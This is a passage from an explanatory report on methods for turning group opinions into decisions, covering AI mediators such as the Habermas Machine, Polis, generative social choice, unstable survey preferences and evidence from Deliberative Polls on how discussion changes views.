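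To see whose views the statements reflected, the researchers used a program that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line between "no, I disagree" and "yes, I agree". They then worked out how much weight each side's opinions needed to explain where the group statement fell. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which matched minorities' average share of their groups (29%), and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because minorities objected to initial statements that leaned towards the majority, and the revisions took those objections into account.

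The measure is fairly rough. The positions of people's texts on the line correlated at 0.64 with the positions they stated on a scale. It also shows only which way a text leans, so a statement could be in exactly the right place and still leave out the minority's reasons, which may be what the minority cares about most.

### Mediators since 2024

Newer methods build on the 2024 machine. Its small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model prompted only with written instructions. Both models are old, but the result is a reason to train a mediator on real people's rankings before relying on a general chatbot.

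Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a fairness rule while generating a statement. They represent each person by a language model given that person's opinion. As the program writes, a few characters or a word at a time, it keeps the partial versions that suit the least satisfied person best. In the health budget example, this rule would choose 35%, because that figure minimizes the largest distance from anyone's ideal.

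They scored each finished statement by how unlikely it was according to the model of the least satisfied person, so lower scores are better. Their best method averaged 2.87 over three test questions, compared with 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine built on a newer model and 15.69 for the original Habermas Machine's statements. These figures exaggerate the gap, because their best method had searched for low scores on this measure and a different model had written the original's statements. No people rated the statements. When Blair and Larson compared similar model scores with ratings from 42 people, the correlation was positive but fairly low.

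Group size is the other limit, because a statement that has to please a thousand people instead of five could end up short and bland. In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The mediator would write a statement for each table, then one for each cluster of ten tables, then one for everybody, and participants could inspect the text at every level. They say the idea still needs testing. One risk is that a view held by one person in ten, spread evenly, would be outnumbered nine to one at every table and might disappear before the second stage. Low and colleagues add that they built proxies because a faster mediator doesn't save participants any reading or writing.

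### How Polis groups people

Polis collects participants' votes on one another's statements rather than writing a common text. Each vote is "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The votes form a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most cells stay empty because hardly anyone votes on every statement.

The software then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike are close together, and divides the map into a few clusters. It doesn't use the text of the statements or anyone's age, sex or party. If two people gave the same answers on housing, parking and parks, it puts them near each other even if they had opposite reasons.

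The clusters can be used to find *bridging* statements, which have support from people who usually disagree. One way to score a statement is to multiply together the proportions of each cluster that agree with it. Suppose one cluster has 80 people and the other has 20. Statement X has the support of 95% of the large cluster and 10% of the small one, while statement Y has the support of 70% of each. X is more popular overall, at 78% against 70%, but Y has the higher bridging score, at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 against 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095.

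Polis can select only from statements that somebody submitted, so it cannot produce a compromise that nobody wrote down. The clusters also depend on the statements. If nobody submits one about taxes, people who are deeply divided over taxes may end up in the same cluster. Revel and Pénigaud quote Polis's chief executive, Colin Megill, who calls the conversations "labor-intensive to moderate effectively" and says the results are often dense with information.

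### Lists with a guarantee

*Generative social choice*, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, also produces a set of views, but its candidates are all the statements that anyone could write. In a pilot with hundreds of participants, it produced five statements to represent American opinion on how far chatbots should adapt to their users. *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) extended the method to statements of different lengths and to language models that make mistakes.

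The method uses a language model to predict how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, and to write a statement, within a word limit, that as many people as possible would rate at or above a given level. The program starts at the highest rating and has the model write a statement. If the model predicts that enough people would rate it that highly, the program adds it to the list and sets those people aside, since the statement now represents them. When no statement gets enough support, the program lowers the required rating by a point and tries again.

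The number of supporters a statement needs depends on its length, because each person controls an equal share of the words. If 41 people share a list of 164 words, each controls four words, so a 40-word statement needs ten supporters.

The guarantee is a property called *balanced justified representation*. Let *n* be the number of people, *B* the word limit for the whole list and *c* the length of a statement. The program assigns every person to one statement on the list, in numbers proportional to the statements' lengths. A group of people has a valid complaint if all of the following are true:

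- the group has at least *c* × *n* / *B* members, rounded up;
- there is a statement of length *c* that every member would rate at *θ* or higher;
- every member rates their assigned statement below *θ*.

A list satisfies the property if there is a way to assign people that leaves no group with a valid complaint.

In the health budget, suppose there is room for two statements of equal length, so a group needs three members (5 / 2, rounded up). A list with "about 50%" and "about 60%" would fail because the people at 10, 20 and 30 are all at least 20 points from both figures, but within 10 points of 20%. The list with 20% and 50% passes. Balanced representation also takes length into account. If nine people hold one view and one holds the opposite, a list with one sentence for each would suggest an even split, so nine-tenths of the words go to the view that nine people hold.

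If the language model does both jobs perfectly, the list is certain to satisfy the property. Boehmer and colleagues prove how the guarantee weakens when the model makes errors. A group is then sure of protection only if it is larger than normal and the people in it are more dissatisfied:

minimum size = the normal size × 1 / (*γ* × *μ*)

shortfall in rating = more than 2*β* + *δ*

Here *β* is the largest error in a predicted rating, and *δ* is how far people's ratings of a new statement can fall below the level the program specified. *γ* is the statement's support as a fraction of the most any statement could get, and *μ* accounts for the model's tendency to write less than the word limit permits.

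Suppose predictions are off by at most one point on a six-point scale, new statements get at least 80% of the possible support, and there are no other errors. The guarantee then covers a group only if it is at least 1.25 times the normal size and rates its assigned statements more than two points below *θ*. If predictions can be off by two points, the gap must exceed four points, so the guarantee rules out only the case where a group would rate a missing statement 6 and rates its assigned statements 1. Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no method with equally inaccurate predictions can guarantee a smaller shortfall for groups of normal size.

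The program can run without an estimate of how large these errors are, but anyone judging the strength of the guarantee needs one. Boehmer and colleagues point out that GPT-4o, the model they used, has no guaranteed level of accuracy. In their simulations, the lists were much fairer than the worst case the mathematics allows.

They also tried a working version, PROSE, on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments by 41 people in a Polis conversation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE's lists averaged ratings of 3.4 to 3.9 out of 6, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for four simpler methods. For Bowling Green, 5% of the alternative statements they tested gave some group a valid complaint against PROSE's list, versus 13 to 37% for the other methods.

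Those ratings came from GPT-4o, not from the people concerned. Boehmer and colleagues used different instructions for the rater and for PROSE's own predictions, and found that the ratings and predictions agreed only weakly. This weak agreement makes it less likely that PROSE won because it was judged by its own predictions. But it also means that at least one of the two must often be wrong about what people would think, and the guarantee depends on such predictions.

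### Summaries of thousands of opinions

A simpler method, which many conveners will use, is to give a language model all the comments and ask for a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on 3,000 opinions, 300 for each of ten questions about technology and public policy. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary from their own point of view. The researchers used these ratings to train a small program to judge summaries. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge.

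The 18 models averaged between 0.55 and 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality of the summaries improved as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. This suggests that if a convener has thousands of responses, a single summary of them all may capture little more than a summary of a hundred would.

The researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, tariffs and how AI changes people's lives, and asked the people who wrote them whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Summaries were less representative of those who answered yes. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs, slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and the worst of the 18 models, and about 0.02 on AI.

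They also used software to find unusual opinions, such as a claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. These fared worse than the rest by 0.03 to 0.04, while randomly chosen opinions differed by at most 0.002. Fewer than one in ten of the people in either minority were also in the other, so a convener who checks for only one kind of minority will miss most of the other. People who feel outnumbered often express common views hesitantly, whereas people with rare arguments often don't realise their arguments are unusual.

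The judging program is only moderately accurate and the models date from 2025, so the exact sizes of the gaps deserve little weight. Still, these summaries gave minorities less than their share, whereas the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave them more. The most likely explanation is that members of a small group could read and object to the draft, while nobody could object to these summaries. The two studies measured different things, though, and no experiment has yet added a round of critiques to a summary of a thousand opinions.

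### Whether approval is the right aim

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) object to the whole approach in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*. They use "technosolutionism" to mean offering technology as a fix for political problems. They argue that it removes politics from deliberation, leaves the economic power behind AI unquestioned, and draws attention away from mass politics and collective action.

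In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects more specifically that the machine's design makes agreement the goal, keeps each participant in a private space and lets people only write and rate opinions. A language model even generated the questions, and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive remarks. Volpe argues that the design also rests on a misreading of Habermas. According to the summary of this argument in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Habermas never proposed organising deliberation so that it ends in consensus.

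People can approve of a text without having deliberated. In a discussion, someone who makes a claim may have to defend it to a person who disagrees, and may find that they cannot. With a mediator, an objection leads to a new draft, and nobody has to defend their claim against it. People can also approve of vague wording because it avoids the dispute.

In their 2026 article, Tessler and colleagues answer much of this without naming these critics. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't personally believe it. A group statement can therefore record points of both agreement and disagreement, and this record can set the agenda for the next meeting. They want people to treat the machine's texts as proposals they can amend or reject. They accept that private mediation may lose the trust and empathy people build face to face, and say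 that nobody yet knows how much this affects the quality of a proposal or its later acceptance. They also point out that small face-to-face meetings disadvantage everyone affected by the decision who has no seat.

This is a good but partial answer to the charge that the method must hide disagreement. The 2024 machine learned from people's rankings and ratings, so a statement that sets out a disagreement honestly will reach the group only if the reward model predicts that people will rank it above one that smooths it over. The reply is weaker on power. Tessler and colleagues list who should train and run such a system among the open questions, and Oleart and Palomo Hernández put that question first.

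Revel and Pénigaud take a position between the two. They think these tools can help a group learn about itself, but warn against using them to make binding decisions. On that view, it matters less that approval is an imperfect aim, because people can still argue with the result.

An experiment could settle part of the dispute. The 2024 study's comparison group read and rated one another's opinions but never talked, so the results don't show whether a machine mediator does better or worse than a conversation. A trial could give some groups the mediator and others an hour's discussion, then test how well members can explain the views of those who still disagree with them.

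## Answers that do not express a stable preference

All the methods described so far treat an answer as evidence of a preference that the person already holds. Sometimes the person has no preference, or forms one while answering that would have been different if the convener had worded the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who train language models on human ratings have worked hard on combining the ratings but have done very little to check whether they express preferences. A council that sorts and counts residents' answers could also neglect this check.

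### Four kinds of unstable answer

A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. The political scientist Philip Converse described the problem in 1964, using a survey that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about every two years. On a typical question, about 65% of people took the same side twice, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin. If everyone either had a fixed view or tossed a coin, only about 30% had a view, because 30% plus half of the remaining 70% is 65%.

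Converse could also distinguish random answers from real changes of mind. If views change gradually, a recent answer should predict the next one better than an older answer does. In this survey, answers from four years earlier predicted people's positions as well as answers from two years earlier, as would happen if some people never changed their views and the rest answered at random.

A *constructed preference* forms while the person is answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in how the question was asked or answered, such as a confusing scale or a participant who skims. A *weakly formed preference* is real but unsettled, so the person knows roughly what they want but not how much of it.

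| Kind of answer | Example from the health budget | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Someone who has never thought about prevention says 30% on Monday and 70% on Thursday. | Repeat the question later. The answers scatter. |
| Constructed preference | Someone backs an operation with a "90% survival rate" and opposes one with a "10% mortality rate". | Reword the question without changing its meaning. The answer follows the wording. |
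| Measurement artefact | Someone in a hurry picks whichever option comes first. | Reverse the order of the options. The answer follows the position. |
| Weakly formed preference | Someone wants more prevention but says 55% one day and 65% the next. | Ask related questions. The answers lean the same way, though the figures vary. |

These tests overlap. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people with weakly formed views may also contradict themselves on related questions, so the convener has to consider the subject and how extreme the answers are. The tests also don't detect people who consistently interpret a question differently from others. For example, if one participant takes "prevention" to mean vaccines and another takes it to mean cycle lanes, both can pass every test.

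### Preference reversals

The clearest evidence that people construct their preferences comes from experiments in which changing the form of the question reverses the answer. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 article by Slovic, reviews two decades of these experiments. In one, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people at a Las Vegas casino two bets. The safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and otherwise lost 24. The long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. Each bet wins 9 chips on average.

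When people chose between the safe bet and the long shot, they split about evenly. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet. Slovic's explanation is that when people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, whereas when they choose, they pay more attention to the odds. The reversals therefore go in a predictable direction, unlike random errors.

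The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 possible flaws, including weak incentives and the fact that the experimenters were psychologists, but still found preference reversals. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A deliberation has repetition and feedback, but participants don't lose money for contradicting themselves.

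Policy questions can produce even larger gaps. In an experiment on road safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% preferred the programme that saved more lives. Choosing encourages people to look for a reason they can defend, such as saving more lives, while filling in a figure makes them trade lives against money. A convener who used only one question format would not learn that the other gives the opposite result.

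In their book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic describe people as building preferences from whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. In a consultation, the convener supplies most of these cues.

### Inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two collections of ratings. In PRISM, people rated chatbots' replies to them. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Ghafouri and colleagues used a program to score how close in meaning the items rated by the same person were. They paired items with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM and 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more.

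By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median participant was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms, so a few careless participants cannot account for the result.

But the rates depend heavily on the counting method. A wider search of PRISM at the same similarity threshold found 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. The 15-point cut-off is roughly one standard deviation of the differences in a person's scores. Raising it to two standard deviations more than halves the rate in both collections. In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful, so similar requests should sometimes get different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that four of the seven similar pairs differed in substance. In one pair, for example, one request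 was about how a school records grades, and the other was about pupils' personal details in general.

The remaining three pairs are a better test, because each contains the same request worded in two ways. People's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

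PRISM also contained 44 inconsistent pairs in which someone had scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by hand.

| Kind of answer | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100. |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54. |
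| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question scored 47 and 1. |
| Weakly formed preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person scored 63 and 85. |

The researchers picked these cases because they were inconsistent, so the table does not show that 57% of all answers are non-attitudes. They also sorted the cases by their own judgment of whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. Someone may think a greeting is fine but not know whether "fine" means 50 or 100, which would make that case an artefact. All 25 non-attitudes concerned small talk or plain facts, partly because the researchers expected people to have preferences about opinions and values. Converse's survey, though old, is better evidence of how common non-attitudes are on policy questions.

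Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency changes group results. They measured how much each person's PluriHarms ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of the same person's ratings. The half of participants with less variation rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. They then simulated majority votes by groups of five. Drawing the groups only from the more consistent half flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. However, their appendix gives the number of flipped requests as 17, which would be 11% of all 150, and they do not explain the difference.

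A bigger problem is that the measure is not a retest. Requests on the same theme differed in severity, so a participant who carefully gives low scores to mild requests and high scores to severe ones can look less consistent than one who rates the whole theme as dangerous. The second participant will also have a higher average, so the 13-point gap could appear even if everyone answered reliably. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal participants tended to give lower harm ratings, which suggests that leniency is partly a matter of outlook. Filtering people by this measure could therefore remove a point of view as well as unreliable answers.

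### Retests

In a retest, the same person answers the same question again, so researchers don't have to judge which items are equivalent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With only ten participants, these figures are imprecise, and the difference between 74% and 59% could be due to chance.

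When people answer the same two-way question twice, a 68% match between their answers has at least two explanations. Everybody might have a preference and pick their preferred option 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or 36% of people might have a fixed view while the rest answer at random, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. Each answer is useful evidence in the first case, but the convener learns nothing from most answers in the second. The convener would have to ask each person many times to find out which is true.

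*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies in which people were asked, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The larger study, with 82 participants, repeated six pairs of patients twice per session, in varying order. The researchers measured how often people gave their own most frequent answer, so random answers would score slightly above 50%. The average was about 99% for pairs on which almost everybody agreed and 86% to 88% for controversial ones. Misclicks are unlikely to explain the inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

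*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved several trade-offs. About half relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. The paper concludes that researchers cannot tell from choices alone which explanation is right, and that they also need to collect people's reasons.

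These results are more encouraging than Converse's. Most people gave mostly steady answers to a hard moral question that few had probably faced before. But two weeks is much shorter than two years, and the 404 participants were the third of those eligible who kept coming back, so they were probably more careful than average.

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that judging one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items, which is practical for a paid rater who scores 2,000 items but not for a resident who answers a dozen questions. A council can instead test whether a question's wording changes the answers, by giving two wordings to random halves of the participants and comparing the results. It can also add a "don't know" option, which Ghafouri and colleagues say often changes the spread of survey answers dramatically.

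### When averaging works

One might accept that single answers are unreliable and still expect the errors to cancel out in a large group. They do cancel if they are independent and equally likely to go either way. Let *σ* be the typical size of one person's error, *n* the number of people and *b* any shift that affects everyone equally. The average squared error of the group's mean is then

*b*² + *σ*² / *n*

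Suppose people's reported shares for prevention miss their real ideals by about 20 points each, in random directions. The mean is then off by about 9 points for five people and about 1 point for 400. If the question's wording also raises every answer by 15 points, the mean for 400 people is off by about 15. Recruiting more people makes the convener more confident but doesn't remove the error caused by the wording.

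Ghafouri and colleagues' reworded pairs show both patterns. For a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of participants gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences mostly cancelled, and the averages were 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor request, 24% gave very different scores, and the differences did not cancel, with averages of 79.6 and 64.7. One researcher judged the versions equivalent, and some participants may have had good reason to think that "ignoring alarms" made one of them worse.

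Non-attitudes can distort a vote even when they cancel out. Suppose 30% of voters have a view on a proposal and back it by 80% to 20%, while the other 70% choose at random and split evenly. The proposal gets 59% of the vote, which is a simple majority but below the 73% threshold that Camden's panel set for consensus.

Another reply is that richer statistical models can absorb these effects. The Bradley–Terry model, which uses differences in how much people like the options to estimate how likely they are to choose each one, can take extra terms for how erratic each person's answers are and how much each wording shifts them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but say that the four kinds of answer need different treatment. The convener should leave out a non-attitude, ask more carefully about a constructed preference, repair the question or procedure behind an artefact and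 keep a weakly formed preference, but a single noise term can't distinguish between these cases. They add that people who answered inconsistently leaned towards lenient harm ratings, which a standard noise model handles badly.

The point about leniency is weak, because a model can include a term for each person's leniency and because the measure of inconsistency is doubtful. The argument for different treatment is stronger. With enough data from the road-safety experiment, a model could estimate the effect of the question's form precisely, but the estimate wouldn't show whether 67% or 4% of people really preferred the programme that saved more lives. Somebody has to decide which form of question should count, or ask the participants to reconcile their answers.

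### Building a preference with help

A constructed preference can still be worth having. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts weakly prefers A, and that training a model on that preference can be defensible. Slovic goes further, arguing that people routinely construct their preferences about complex and unfamiliar matters, so there is often no underlying preference for better questions to uncover. The convener can still influence how carefully people construct their preferences.

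Slovic quotes an earlier article he wrote with Robin Gregory and Lichtenstein about surveys that put a money value on the environment. The article recommended that survey designers work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". It advised them to split the decision into separate aims, ask how much each aim matters to the person and combine the answers by an explicit method.

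For the health budget, a facilitator might explain what each extra 10% for prevention would buy and what it would take away from hospitals. Each person would then say how many weeks of extra waiting for surgery they would accept to prevent one early death. If someone asks for 60% for prevention but their answer about waiting implies 40%, the facilitator points out the conflict, and the person can revise either figure or explain why both are right. The result is a better guide to what the person wants than a number they gave in ten seconds, because they have considered the question in two forms and can give a reason for their answer.

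The main objection is that whoever helps people form a preference also gains influence over it. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's work on doctors who help patients choose a treatment. If the doctor's explanations help create the patient's preference, the doctor can't claim to be only following the patient's wishes. MacLean wants doctors to be aware of this and to avoid dominating the patient, but offers no simple guidelines. Slovic thinks that very different justifications can be equally legitimate if people have thought them through, but it is hard for an outsider to verify that they have.

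A convener could at least check how much facilitators and their materials affect the answers by randomly splitting the panel in half and giving each half a different facilitator with separately written materials. If the halves give very different answers, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the facilitators or their materials have shaped the result, and the convener should not present either half's answer as what the public wants.

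## How deliberation changes preferences

Discussion can lead people to learn or to change their values, the two things that alter a preference itself. It can also change how they see the whole choice.

The person whose ideal share for prevention is 20% believes that raising it to 30% would prevent 20 early deaths a year and add four weeks to the wait for surgery. They would accept one extra week for every ten deaths prevented, so four weeks would have to prevent 40 deaths, and they stay at 20%. If a doctor convinces them that the rise would prevent 50 deaths, they move to 30% because their beliefs about consequences have changed. If they still expect only 20 deaths to be prevented but, after listening to a bereaved family, come to accept a week's wait for every four, they also move to 30%, this time because their values have changed. The convener sees the same move from 20% to 30% in both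 cases.

Discussion can also change the *dimension*, the scale along which people compare the options. Suppose three residents are choosing between 0, 30 and 60%. One ranks them 0, 30, 60 and another ranks them 30, 60, 0. The third thinks the council should do a job properly or leave it alone, and ranks them 60, 0, 30. Majorities then prefer 0 to 30, 30 to 60 and 60 to 0, so every option loses to another. If the third resident comes to see the choice as a balance between current and future patients, they may still like 60% best but put 30% ahead of 0%. Nobody's favourite has changed, but all three rankings are now single-peaked and 30% beats both alternatives.

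### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

The best evidence on dimensions comes from List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They call agreement about the dimension *meta-agreement*, and describe how it could arise in a discussion about energy. People learn that some sources are cheap but dirty and others clean but expensive, so they place coal at one end of a line, wind at the other and natural gas in between. Each person's ranking of the sources is then single-peaked along that line.

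To measure this, the researchers looked for the order of the options under which the largest proportion of people had single-peaked rankings, and recorded that proportion. In the example above, it rises from two-thirds to 1. If nobody ranks two options equally, the lowest possible proportion is two-thirds for three options and one-third for four.

They compared rankings before and after nine Deliberative Polls, which covered 13 issues in Texas, Connecticut, Australia and Britain. The proportion rose by 0.10 on average. It rose by 0.13 on the ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention, but did not rise on the three that people had already argued about for months or years, such as the British monarchy.

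One of the Texas polls asked how an electricity company should meet future demand. Beforehand, 99 of the 146 people with a clear first choice wanted new wind or solar plants. Afterwards, only 32 of 206 did, and the majority preferred energy conservation. The proportion with single-peaked rankings rose from 0.39, barely above the minimum for four options, to 0.52. So these participants agreed less about the best option, but their rankings fitted a common order better. This was the usual pattern across the 13 issues, only four of which showed increased agreement on a favourite.

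In Australia, by contrast, the proportion of participants with single-peaked rankings fell from 0.83 to 0.78, although the number whose first choice was a president appointed by parliament rose from 69 to 209 of about 330.

Participants could have produced the same result without much thought by copying the rankings of politicians they liked. List and colleagues tested this by splitting each sample by how many factual questions people answered correctly at the end. The proportion rose by 0.15 among the better informed and 0.05 among the rest, and the better informed gained more on all ten issues with enough questions to test. This is evidence against pure copying but doesn't rule it out, since an attentive participant learns politicians' positions as well as facts. Knowledge at the end also partly reflects what people knew when they arrived.

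It is also unclear how often a single dimension can be found. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, doubt that single-peaked preferences are as easy to reach by this route as its supporters suggest. According to the summary in Sahrani (2025), *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, they argue that everyone has to understand the dimension in the same way and place every option at the same point on it. Someone who accepts the case for both ends of the dimension may start to value balance for its own sake, which adds a second dimension. The Texas figures are consistent with these doubts, since nearly half the participants in that poll still had rankings that did not fit the common order after a weekend of discussion.

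### The New Haven experiment

A before-and-after comparison can't show whether the discussion caused the change. Participants in a Deliberative Poll also receive an invitation, read a briefing and talk to their families, and any of these could change their answers. In *Disaggregating deliberation's effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) used a randomised experiment in and around New Haven, Connecticut, to separate the effect of the discussion from the effects of the rest of the process.

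The 133 participants discussed whether to expand the local airport and whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue from new commercial developments. Half of the groups, chosen at random, discussed the airport first, and the rest discussed revenue sharing first. All participants answered the same questions by telephone before the event, again after the first session, and again at the end of the weekend. At the second survey, each half had discussed only one issue, so it served as the comparison group for the issue it had not yet discussed. Both halves had received the invitation and the briefing.

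People who had already discussed revenue sharing had changed their opinions dramatically, while those still waiting to discuss it had not changed theirs, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The sessions had a smaller effect on views about the airport. The region's most popular newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times, so most people had probably already heard the arguments about the airport.

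The proportion of participants with single-peaked rankings on revenue sharing rose from 0.52 to 0.80 over the whole exercise. List and colleagues report that in each half of the participants, most or all of this rise came between the surveys before and after its revenue-sharing session. This is strong evidence that the sessions had an effect, though it comes from one region and two issues. Each session combined small-group discussion with questions to experts, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also can't show whether people were learning or conforming.

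### Extremes, conformity and domination

In 2002 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that discussion tends to push a group towards a more extreme version of the view it started with. Doubters keep quiet because they want approval, so the group hears mostly arguments for the side it already favours. If this is typical, a convener who asks about preferences again after a discussion will get answers that are more extreme and no better informed.

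Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions*, checked for this in 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Most groups discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of group and issue. The researchers put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured three things:

- *homogenisation*, a fall in the spread of opinions within the group;
- *polarisation*, a move by the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale;
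- *domination*, a move by the group's average towards the starting average of its more advantaged members, meaning men, the better educated or the better off.

The five people deciding the health budget start with an average of 32, so the nearer end of the scale is 0. If all five cut their figures by 8 points, the average falls to 24 and the group has polarised, but the spread stays the same. If they instead end at 20, 25, 30, 35 and 50, the average is still 32 and the group has homogenised without polarising.

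| Change | How often it occurred | Average size on the 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% of cases | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022, a slight move towards the middle |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5%, depending on the kind of advantage | −0.015 to 0.008 |

These averages are very small, although the typical individual moved by 0.20. Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved towards each other, and the advantaged generally moved slightly further.

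Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing arguments and not giving in to the group. The figures show that extreme shifts are not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence about why people changed their views, because people can conform in either direction and such shifts would cancel out in the averages. The measure of domination also can't show who talked most. Fishkin, who devised the Deliberative Poll, is an author of all three studies of these polls described here, so it would be useful for other teams to repeat the analysis.

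Sunstein's claim may still hold for other kinds of meeting. Luskin and colleagues accept that some designs produce strong homogenisation and polarisation, and point to features of Deliberative Polls that work against both. Organisers assign people to groups at random, supply balanced briefings and collect opinions in anonymous questionnaires. They also discourage shows of hands and never ask the group to reach a decision. When a group is asked to agree, opinions narrow partly because members are following instructions. Camden's panel had to reach a 73% threshold for consensus, so the high support for its final list is only weak evidence that residents' private views had converged.

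### Models of discussion without arguments

Discussion could in principle make a group's preferences less coherent. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated participants who rank a few options, with ties allowed. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, explain the model and extend it. Participants take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, everyone else moves to the ranking *r* that minimises

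√(*w* × *d*(announced ranking, *r*)² + (1 − *w*) × *d*(own ranking, *r*)²)

Here *d* measures how much two rankings differ, and *w* is the weight a listener gives the speaker. If *w* is 0, the listener keeps their ranking, and if it is one-half, they move halfway to the speaker's. A round ends when everyone has spoken, and most simulated groups settle within about three rounds.

Because the model allows ties, the researchers looked for *single-plateaued* preferences, where people may like several neighbouring options equally but nobody likes an option less than those on both sides of it. Discussion usually brought groups closer to this pattern. But when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create majority preferences that form a cycle, a problem it is supposed to solve. These results did not depend on whether participants came to share a dimension.

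The order of speaking also mattered. In groups of three, the first speaker's original ranking was the closest to the final group ranking, or tied for closest, 54% of the time, compared with 25% for people who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight. Groups that followed their first speaker more closely also tended to gain more structure, so the gain that List and colleagues attribute to learning could come from groups following whoever happened to speak first.

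That probably did not happen in the Deliberative Polls. The researchers measured structure across the whole sample, and each poll had many small groups whose different first speakers would have pulled them in different directions. A persuasive expert addressing all the participants would be a more plausible source of such an effect.

The simulated participants also announce only their rankings, never their reasons. Sahrani, who repeated the 2021 simulations, objects that these participants have no idea of what the options are like, so the model can't represent meta-agreement. In Sahrani's own model, people also discuss where candidates stand on various policies, which reduced circular majorities and brought preferences closer to single-peaked. When Sahrani compared the model with real opinion changes at an American deliberative event, it fitted better if influence depended on the speaker's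 ego rather than their knowledge. If that is right, people who move towards another participant's view haven't always learned from that participant.

### Reflection before the discussion

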